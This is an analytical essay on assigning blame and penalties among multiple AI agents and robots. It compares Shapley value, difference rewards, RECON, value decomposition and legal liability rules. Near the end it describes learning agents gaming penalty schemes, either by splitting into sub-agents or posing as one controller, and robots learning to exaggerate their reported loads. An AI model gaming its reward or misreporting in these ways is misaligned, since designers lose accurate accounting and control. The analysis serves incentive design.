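In the game with three choices each, both agents still get a blame of 1 when they choose 0. If agent 1 switches from 0 to 1, only agent 1 is pivotal. Two of the three groups contain it, and each of those two could have recovered 1.1, so its blame is 2.2/3, or about 0.73. The improvement now lowers agent 1's blame, but about 0.37 of the shortfall is assigned to neither agent.

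The method keeps symmetry and the null-player property and never assigns more than the shortfall in total. It guarantees performance monotonicity only for changes that leave the same agents pivotal. This restriction is necessary. If we replace every 0.9 in the table with 0.4, agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 1.07 when agent 1 makes the improvement, because agent 2 stops being pivotal and no longer shares the blame.

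Average participation has the same main weakness as fair shares, because each agent's charge stays small when many take part. If the blocked corridor is the only loss, each robot would be charged about 0.24 with four inside and about 0.17 with five. Both charges are below even the Shapley charges. They are also below the 0.3 that each robot gains by entering, so all five would enter.

Two experiments compare the methods. In the first, two agents steer the same figure across a grid. Agent 1 proposes moves, but sometimes treats penalized cells as ordinary ones. Agent 2 can override it. Each override subtracts 0.05 from the reward, while entering one of the worst cells subtracts 0.5 and reaching the goal adds 1. Agent 2 decides when to step in by using a model of how often agent 1 goes wrong, and the experimenters varied how accurate that model was. Agent 2 serves the team best when the model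 is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation also gave agent 2 the least blame when the model was correct, but the Shapley value did not. If agent 2 had tried to minimize its Shapley blame, it would therefore have used an inaccurate model of agent 1. The experiment used one small environment, chosen to demonstrate a failure that the theory had already predicted, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs elsewhere.

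In the second experiment, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 move along a graph and choose between an upper and a lower level at every step. The team earns 1 on a step if the agents choosing the lower level have enough total weight, and loses 1 if not. All four always choose the upper level, so the team always loses. The experimenters set the required weight so that at least one, two, three or four agents would have to switch to the lower level.

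The table gives the total blame, calculated from the definitions, as a multiple of the loss. It also includes the Banzhaf index, which works like the Shapley value but weights every group equally, and max-efficient rationality, which assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented.

| Agents that must change | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
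|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| at least 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| at least 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 |
| all 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 |

When any one of the four agents could have prevented the loss alone, marginal contribution penalizes each of them for the whole loss, for a total of 4. That total doesn't harm the incentives, as the invariance argument showed. The defect appears when at least two agents have to act together to prevent the loss. No agent can then gain anything by acting alone, so marginal contribution penalizes nobody and the agents have no reason to change.

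The sum condition is useful here because it requires the charges to add up to the loss, so someone is always charged for a failure of coordination. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this explanatory power, and they note that a method that never assigns blame would satisfy all of their original properties except efficiency. But a designer can avoid zero charges without making their total equal the loss. The degree of responsibility also stays positive in such cases, and it has no fixed total.

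### Doubt about who did what

All these methods require the agents' policies, which a designer can usually only estimate from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues borrow a principle from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They call a method Blackstone consistent if uncertainty about the policies never raises an agent's blame above its level under known policies. To achieve this, they calculate each agent's blame under every policy that fits the evidence and assign it the lowest result.

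Giving each agent the benefit of the doubt protects it from undeserved penalties but can leave much of the harm unpenalized. Suppose a log shows that either robot A or robot B blocked the corridor, but not which one. Each robot is innocent in one of the two possible histories, so neither is penalized. Splitting the harm equally between them would make the penalties add up to the harm, but it would penalize an innocent robot for half the harm.

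In the experiments, using the estimated policies directly tended to over-blame agents, increasingly so as uncertainty grew. The cautious version of the Shapley value never over-blamed them, but the total blame it assigned shrank as uncertainty grew. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame under even slight uncertainty. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, although it assigned less in total than the Shapley value.

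In an appendix, Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of under-blaming. Agents that expect reduced penalties have less reason to behave well, so there is a trade-off between sparing the innocent and encouraging good conduct.

The argument for sparing the innocent is weaker for a training penalty, and Holmstrom's reasoning supports penalties that add up to more than the harm. If the log doesn't show whether A or B was responsible, a robot that blocks the corridor gets no penalty under the cautious rule and a penalty of 1/2 under the even split. To make it bear the whole harm, the designer has to give both robots a penalty of 1, for a total of twice the harm. Both robots then have the right incentive, provided that the innocent robot's conduct doesn't affect whether the log is unclear, because it then can't change its own penalty. Holding both robots fully responsible would be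 indefensible in an accident report that people will read as a verdict.

### A test with real robots

RECON, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method for dividing a team's penalty, satisfies the sum condition and has done well in experiments, which might look like evidence that penalties should add up to the harm.

RECON starts from robots that have each learned to do their own task as well as possible. A central monitor works out the joint penalty $R_N$ for the side effects of their combined conduct. For each robot, the method then looks at situations that differ only in features which that robot controls and which bear on the side effect, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. It finds the lowest joint penalty $R_N^{\min,i}$ among them and calculates

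$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N - R_N^{\min,i}\big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\, R_N$$

where $R_N^*$ is the highest joint penalty possible and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second formula scales the charges $B_i$ so that they add up to the joint penalty.

The first formula gives every robot a positive share, however little it could have done. Suppose robots A and B block a corridor, either could have prevented it, and robot C is parked. If the harm is 1 and no greater harm is possible, then $b$ is 1 for A and B and 1/2 for C, ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$. The penalties are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1, but C is penalized for sitting still, so the method violates the null-player property.

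Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested it on two small wheeled robots making deliveries in a room whose layout made some side effects unavoidable. They recorded how often the robots were in a state that caused a side effect.

| Method | Side-effect states |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| RECON with supervised learning | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

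(The considerate reward is an earlier method that mixes a robot's own task reward with a term for its effect on others. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think that it did worse than no penalty because, with few robots, the joint penalties were too small to make each one careful.)

We can't tell from the test whether the sum condition produced the large gap between 10% and 39%. The version of RECON in the robot test also used supervised learning to extend the penalties to situations that the robots had not yet met, and its training data included the hypothetical situations. The difference reward was tested without supervised learning. Without it, a robot that changes its route to avoid one penalty may cause other side effects that it has not been given a penalty for.

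In simulations of underwater sampling, a shared kitchen and a warehouse, RECON without the supervised learning also beat the difference reward, so the learning can't be the whole explanation. The two methods still differed in how they calculated blame. RECON compares the actual penalty with the lowest one the robot could have brought about, while the formula printed for the difference reward subtracts the highest. That may be a misprint, but if the experiments used that formula, the robots faced an odd version of the difference reward.

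In RECON, each robot first finds the policies that do its task as well as possible, or nearly so, and then picks the one with the lowest penalty, rather than weighing the penalty against its task reward. So if the designer multiplied every charge by ten, the robots would behave the same. Scaling the charges to add up to the harm can still matter, because it changes how one situation compares with another, but it can't be needed to make the charges large enough. A direct test would keep the same $b_i$, planner and supervised learning, and compare robots whose charges add up to the joint penalty with robots whose charges don't.

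### Learning from a shared reward

Research on teams of learning agents has been through a similar debate about sums. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, train a team on one shared reward. Each agent learns a score $Q_i$ for its own actions, and the method requires the scores to add up to the value of the joint action:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \sum_i Q_i$$

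If this holds, each agent can simply pick its own highest-scoring action, and the joint choice will be the best one. Rashid and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this purpose doesn't need a sum. Their method, QMIX, lets the total be any function of the scores that never falls when one of them rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{total}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

A team value of $Q_1 + 3Q_2$ satisfies this condition but not VDN's, unless the scores are rescaled. Many nonlinear functions that no rescaling can turn into a sum also satisfy it. The weaker condition lets a team learn a wider range of tasks while its agents still act separately.

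The sum in VDN is over predictions of future reward, whereas penalties would have to add up to a harm that has already occurred, so the success of QMIX doesn't settle the question about penalties. Still, both methods were designed to make separate choices serve a joint aim, and an exact sum turned out to be unnecessary for that. Even QMIX's weaker condition can be too strict. If two robots share a corridor with room for one, entering is better for a robot only when the other stays out. No fixed ranking of a robot's own actions captures that, so if the robots choose simultaneously, neither VDN nor QMIX can represent it exactly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider value decomposition unsuitable for their own problem because it doesn't let each robot plan separately and requires too much computation for hundreds of robots.

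The same choice arises again in teams of language models. *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its models on a joint reward, which amounts to crediting each with the whole result. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested language-model agents reason about their marginal contributions, negotiate prices for their help and redistribute the reward after the task. The total matters in *Shapley-Coop* because agents dividing a fixed payment can't hand out more than they received.

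### Where a sum or a cap is useful

Compensation also has to add up to the harm. If the people who can't get through the corridor lose 1 unit, they should receive 1 unit, and somebody has to provide it. Under the difference reward, the owners of four robots would pay 4 units in total, which is 3 more than the victims need. The owners of five robots would pay nothing, so the victims would go without compensation.

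Giving the victims whatever the penalties raise would be a mistake, because a worker who loses 1 and receives 4 profits from a blocked corridor and might encourage a fourth robot to enter. Rasmusen saw the same problem with an outsider who profits from a team's failure. The designer could instead pay the victims exactly what they lost and keep the surplus in a fund for the days when five robots enter. Shapley shares would be a reasonable way to bill the owners for the remainder. The bill can differ from the training penalty, as long as an owner doesn't feed the bill back into the robot's reward.

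A limit on the total can also guarantee that no equilibrium is very bad. Suppose there are five robots and five blockages. Unless a robot clears them, one blockage will do 1 unit of harm and the others will do 0.9 each. Each blockage needs only one robot, so the robots can prevent 4.6 units of harm by spreading out. Suppose also that, without a limit, every robot at a blockage gets credit for all the harm prevented there. If all five are at the largest blockage, each gets 1 unit of credit and would get only 0.9 by moving, so they all stay. Together they get 5 units of credit for preventing 1 unit of harm.

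Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that this can't happen under certain conditions. Let $W$ be the harm prevented and $u_i$ robot $i$'s credit. Adding a robot must never reduce $W$, and the amount it adds must not increase when more robots are already helping. Each robot's credit must be at least as large as the amount it adds, and the credits must total at most $W$. Then every equilibrium prevents at least half as much harm as the best arrangement.

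To see why, let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the best arrangement. Imagine adding the robots' best posts to the posts they already occupy. This can't prevent less than $a^*$ alone, and each added post contributes no more than the credit that robot $i$ would get by moving there. At an equilibrium, no robot would gain credit by moving. Therefore

$$W(a^*) \le W(a) + \sum_i u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \le W(a) + \sum_i u_i(a) \le 2W(a)$$

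The last step requires only that the total not exceed the cap, so an exact sum is sufficient but not necessary. If the robots at a blockage split the credit equally, each of the five at the largest blockage gets 0.2 and has good reason to leave. The difference reward also stays within the cap in this setting, and gives each of them 0 until it moves. The guarantee doesn't cover the blocked corridor, where adding a fourth robot lowers the total value and adding a fifth raises it.

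Requiring the penalties to add up exactly to the harm can rule out the best result. Suppose two robots can work on two blockages, one that would cause 1 unit of harm and one that would cause 0.4. The team does best with one robot at each, which prevents 1.4 units. If robots at the same blockage split the credit equally, the robot at the smaller one gets 0.4 but could get 0.5 by joining the other, so it moves, and the team prevents only 1 unit. Under the difference reward, it would get nothing by moving, because the other robot already prevents that harm, so it stays.

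Marden and Wierman showed in 2013 that if the credit for each place must add up exactly to the value produced there, and may depend only on what happens there, no rule for sharing it guarantees that the best arrangement is an equilibrium. Giving one of the two robots priority would fix the example, since the other would get nothing by joining it. But this fails if the robot with priority is the only one that can reach the smaller blockage, because that robot would take the full unit at the larger one, and the smaller one would still cause harm.

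## Whether like agents must be treated alike

When two robots shared the credit for clearing one blockage, giving one of them priority would have sent the other to the blockage where the team needed it. But priority would have rewarded them differently for the same work. This is ruled out if a fair division must satisfy symmetry, which requires equal shares for equal contributions. Anonymity, which requires that shares not depend on agents' names, is less restrictive.

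The fairness case for anonymity is that it prevents favouritism. If robots from two firms share a warehouse and one firm computes the penalties, it shouldn't be able to penalise its own robots less for the same blockage. Symmetry also prevents luck from affecting responsibility, as when Baier and colleagues hold two assassins equally responsible whichever bullet arrives first. But symmetry depends only on what each agent contributed to the harm. Suppose two robots block a corridor that either could have kept open. Equal shares hardly seem fair if one was wandering about while the other was delivering medicine.

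Anonymity implies symmetry only for a rule that uses nothing but the harm each group would do. A rule that also uses how much each robot would lose by staying out can be anonymous without being symmetric. It can penalize the wandering robot more without using its name, and if the robots swapped names, the higher penalty would stay with the same machine.

Penalties can create good incentives while treating like agents alike, as the marginal contribution method of Triantafyllou and colleagues shows, but good incentives don't require this symmetry. Adding a different fixed amount to each robot's penalty would break symmetry without changing what any robot does. Requiring equal treatment affects the robots' behavior when it prevents the designer from putting an incentive where it would work.

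### When the penalty reaches only one contributor

Suppose a robot parks a shelf in a corridor every day, leaving just enough room for people to get past, and on one day in five a worker leaves a trolley in the gap. The blockage does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm is 0.2 a day. Parking the shelf further away would reduce the robot's reward by 0.15 a day. The robot and the worker could each have kept the corridor open, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2. The robot's expected penalty is therefore only 0.1 a day, and it keeps parking the shelf in the same place. The other half of the harm is assigned to the worker, but no one is penalised for it. If the robot were penalised for the whole harm, it would park the shelf further away.

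The designer can achieve this by dividing the harm among the robots alone, as in the example of the corridor that people also used, and similar robots will still receive similar penalties.

Penalising a robot in full for every side effect does not by itself make it over-cautious, contrary to one objection. If parking further away reduced its reward by 0.25, the robot would rightly stay where it was. It would be too cautious if workers left trolleys in the gap more often in training than they do in practice.

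A more serious worry is that the robot may interfere with what people do deliberately. Suppose a worker blocks the corridor with a trolley to keep people off a wet floor. If the designer's measure counts this as harm, a robot penalized for every blockage will push the trolley away. A difference reward has the same effect. Setting its negative penalties to zero would remove the robot's reason to move the trolley, but also its reason to help when somebody blocks the corridor by mistake.

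The full charge may also place the burden on the wrong party. If the worker would lose only 0.05 by leaving the trolley elsewhere on the days when it matters, the average loss would be 0.01 a day, compared with 0.15 for the robot. Painting a line on the floor to guide the worker might do more good than any penalty for the robot.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this comparison of costs central to accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider" instead of looking for fault. His main aim was to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. He also counted the cost of spreading losses and of running the legal system.

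Suppose robots A and B will block a corridor if both enter, which does 1 unit of harm. Taking another route costs A 0.6 and B 0.8. They contribute equally to the harm, but equal shares lead to the worst result:

| Charge if both enter | What the robots do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 each | both enter | 1.0 |
| 1 for A, nothing for B | A goes round | 0.6 |
| Nothing for A, 1 for B | B goes round | 0.8 |
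| 1 each | one goes round, if they can settle which | 0.6 or 0.8 |

Penalizing one robot for the harm works better than dividing the penalty equally, even if it is the wrong robot. The best rule penalizes whichever robot would lose less by taking a detour, and it can be stated without naming either robot.

Whether like agents are treated differently depends on which losses the designer counts. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the shortfall in a team's total reward, which can include reward lost to detours. When those losses are included, A could have improved the result by 0.4 and B by only 0.2, so the two agents are no longer alike, and their Shapley blame is 0.3 and 0.1 respectively.

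The agents may not know each other's costs. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) considers two strangers who each know only their own cost of acting, and either of whom can prevent an accident. For example, they may be on opposite banks of a river where someone is drowning. In the paper's simplest case, each cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and the harm, which we set to 1. The results below follow from the paper's formulas, except that the row for charging each party in full adds a rule of the kind discussed earlier.

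| Rule | Each party acts if its cost is below | Chance of harm | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the harm equally | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Charge whoever turns out to have had the lower cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Charge one party, named in advance | 1 for that party, 0 for the other | 0 | 0.50 |
| Charge each party for the whole harm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fine each party 0.5 for not acting, harm or no harm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

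Naming one party beforehand, even arbitrarily, works better than looking for the cheapest avoider after the accident. When the parties decide whether to take care, neither knows whether it will turn out to be the cheapest avoider. Each also hopes the other will act, since one party's care spares both from liability. A fine for not acting removes that hope because a party can avoid the fine only by acting itself.

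The last two rules treat the parties alike and still reach the lowest total cost in the table, but their charges don't always add up to the harm. In this example, the problem comes from requiring both equal treatment and the sum condition, so a designer can solve it by dropping either one.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa point out that naming one party is also sometimes wasteful. Suppose either of two robots can clear the way, losing 0.1 if it is empty and 0.9 if it is loaded, and each is loaded half the time. Naming one robot prevents every blockage at an average loss of 0.5. If each robot instead moves only when empty, a blockage occurs a quarter of the time, but the average total loss, including harm from blockages, is 0.35. Penalizing both robots for the whole harm makes this arrangement stable, since a robot that stays put then faces an expected penalty of 0.5, which is more than it loses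 by moving when empty but less than it loses by moving when loaded.

The case for equal shares is stronger when the harm depends on how often agents do something rather than on which of them steps aside. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) study accidents that happen even though both parties took proper care. They find that, other things being equal, the parties should share the loss equally if their activities are equally risky or equally valuable. If one party's activity is much riskier, that party should bear the whole loss. If one activity is riskier but also more valuable, sharing the loss is again better than making either party bear all of it.

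Suppose two robots choose how many trips to make, each trip adds the same amount to the expected harm, and each further trip is worth a little less than the one before. The waste from excessive trips then grows with the square of the fraction of the harm that a robot isn't penalized for. The relative waste is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 if the robots split the penalty equally, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 if one robot bears all of it. So if the shares must add up to the harm, treating like robots alike halves the waste. Penalizing each robot for all the harm its trips add would remove the waste.

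### Waiting for someone else to act

Equal treatment can also leave a task undone. Suppose any one of $n$ robots can mop up a leak, but doing so lowers its reward by 1. If none does, the leak causes 4 units of harm and each robot's reward falls by the full 4. The robots choose at the same moment, unlike the four bystanders at the road accident, who could see what the others did. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced this kind of game in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

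There are equilibria in which one robot mops and the others don't, but identical robots have no obvious way to choose among them. There is only one equilibrium in which they all behave alike, and in it each robot acts at random. If each stays idle with probability $q$, a robot is willing to randomise only if mopping costs as much as it expects to lose by waiting:

$$1 = 4q^{\,n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q^n = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

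The chance that nobody acts, $q^n$, is about 0.06 with two robots and 0.18 with five, and it approaches 0.25 as the group grows. Adding potential helpers makes the harm more likely because each relies more on the others.

Dividing the harm fairly makes the robots less likely to mop. Each robot's Shapley share of the harm is $4/n$. With two robots, each expects a penalty of 2 if the leak spreads, and the chance that neither mops rises to 0.25. With five, each share is 0.8, which is less than what a robot loses by mopping, so none of them ever mops.

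If the designer names one robot and charges it 4 for an untreated leak, it will mop every time and the others can carry on working. This depends on the named robot being reliable. If it breaks down one day in ten and has no deputy, the harm occurs with probability 0.10. That is better than five unnamed robots would do, but worse than two. (Equally frequent breakdowns would raise the unnamed robots' figures to 0.20 and 0.08.)

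Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested whether a difference in costs could single out who should act, as naming that person would. They had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which a thief could steal 50 units from each of two or five victims. Any victim could pay to recover the money for everyone. In the equal groups, this would cost any victim who did it 25 units. In the unequal groups, it would cost one victim 25 units and any of the others 35.

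In the first 15 rounds, victims in equal groups acted 47% of the time when there were two of them and 24% when there were five. But the larger groups didn't lose the money significantly more often, because their members acted more than the 16% of the time that the theory predicts. In the unequal groups, the victim with the lower cost acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five, and the others mostly left it to that person. These groups recovered the money more often than the equal ones.

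Over all 15 rounds, group size still had a significant effect on the low-cost victim, contrary to one of the paper's hypotheses. In the last five rounds, the rates were 90% and 84%, and the difference was no longer significant. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that larger groups need longer to learn whom to rely on, but they looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

They also leave open whether the lower cost gave that person a stronger incentive to act or simply led everyone to expect that person to act. If the second explanation is right, an arbitrary mark that every robot can see might also work. Artificial agents may need such a mark more than people do, because robots that run copies of one policy and observe the same things have no way to settle on one volunteer. *Game-Theoretical Design of an Adaptive Distributed Dissemination Protocol for VANETs* treats message-passing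 between vehicles as a volunteer's dilemma with unequal players.

The bad equilibrium remains even when one robot loses more by mopping than the other. Suppose robot A loses 1 by mopping and robot B loses 2, and each still loses 4 if neither mops. There is an equilibrium in which A mops half the time and B three-quarters of the time, so the robot that loses less by mopping does it less often. In this equilibrium, each robot mops just often enough to make the other indifferent between mopping and not mopping. Because B loses more by mopping, A must be idle more often to make B indifferent. According to Przepiorka and Diekmann, this kind of equilibrium is not stable under evolution, whereas one in which the strongest player acts alone is. That is encouraging for agents that adapt over many episodes, but it doesn't guarantee that agents meeting for the first time will avoid the bad equilibrium.

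### Who counts as one agent

To divide a harm among agents, a designer first has to count them. Suppose A and B each do something that would be enough to cause the harm, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2. Now suppose A hands its part to two sub-agents, A1 and A2, and the part requires both of them. The same things happen in the world, but there are now three agents and six orders in which they could join:

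| Order | Agent that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | A2 |
| A2, A1, B | A1 |
| A1, B, A2 | B |
| A2, B, A1 | B |
| B, A1, A2 | B |
| B, A2, A1 | B |

A1 and A2 each bear 1/6 of the penalty, so A's side now bears 1/3. B bears 2/3, although B did nothing differently. With $k$ sub-agents, all of them necessary for A's part, A's side bears only $1/(k+1)$ of the penalty, or 1/10 when there are nine sub-agents. If a system's reward includes the combined penalty of its sub-agents, it can learn to divide its work solely to reduce that penalty.

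If the harm requires both A and B, splitting A has the opposite effect. A and B again each start with 1/2 of the penalty, but after the split the harm requires all three agents, so each bears 1/3. The two agents that replace A therefore bear 2/3 in total.

Researchers know this as false-name manipulation, in which one participant poses as several. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, study it for voters with different numbers of votes. Their examples apply equally well to a floor that gives way under a certain load. Suppose three robots each carry 2 tonnes, and one of them hands its load to two smaller robots that carry 1 tonne each:

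| Load at which the floor gives way | Share before the split | Combined share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 tonnes | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 tonnes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Aziz and colleagues prove that when a player in an $n$-player game splits in two, its Shapley share changes by a factor of between $2/(n+1)$ and $2n/(n+1)$. For two players, the lower limit is 2/3, so the fall from 1/2 to 1/3 is the largest possible in their setting. For nine players, the share can fall to a fifth of its original value.

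Unlike voters, who want more power, an agent facing a penalty benefits from a smaller share, so the lower limit matters more to a designer. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) considers several large players splitting at once. It proves that their combined Shapley power cannot exceed twice their proportion of the votes, but only conjectures, with numerical support, how far that power can fall.

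Aziz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general. This gives limited protection, because an agent can try different splits during training and keep whichever lowers its penalty. Aziz and colleagues consider false names virtually impossible to detect in open settings such as the internet.

A designer who knows which sub-agents share a controller can divide the harm among controllers first. A's side would then be penalized for 1/2 of the harm, however many sub-agents it used. But agents could also exploit this rule by pretending to share a controller. If three independent agents each do enough to cause a harm, any two of them would together be penalized for 2/3 of it, but for only 1/2 if those two passed as one agent.

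Another remedy is to divide the harm among pieces of work instead of agents. With six separate tonnes on the floor, each tonne has a share of 1/6, so whoever carries 2 tonnes is assigned 1/3 of the harm at every threshold. This works well for identical tonnes but is harder to apply when the work has no natural unit, because the shares then depend on how the designer divides it.

### Roles without names

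A rule can treat agents unequally by referring to their circumstances instead of their names. "Robot A keeps the corridor clear" stops working when A goes out of service, and gives no guidance to a new robot. "The nearest unloaded robot keeps the corridor clear" covers both cases. Under such a rule, a robot also gains nothing by registering under a new name.

When the robots are identical in every relevant respect, a daily draw can choose one of them to mop, provided that they all learn the result before they act. The draw treats them unequally on any given day but equally over time. With five robots and the leak, each mops one day in five, at an average cost of 0.2 a day, compared with 1 in the equilibrium where they all behave alike.

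Rules that depend on costs still allow favouritism, since a firm could choose a measure of cost that favours its own robots. Agents also have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa discuss signals of high cost, such as the markings on an ambulance, and note that people with low costs can often imitate them. If a robot can avoid a duty by reporting a heavy load, it will learn to report one whether or not it is carrying one, so the designer should have the load weighed instead of relying on the robot's report.
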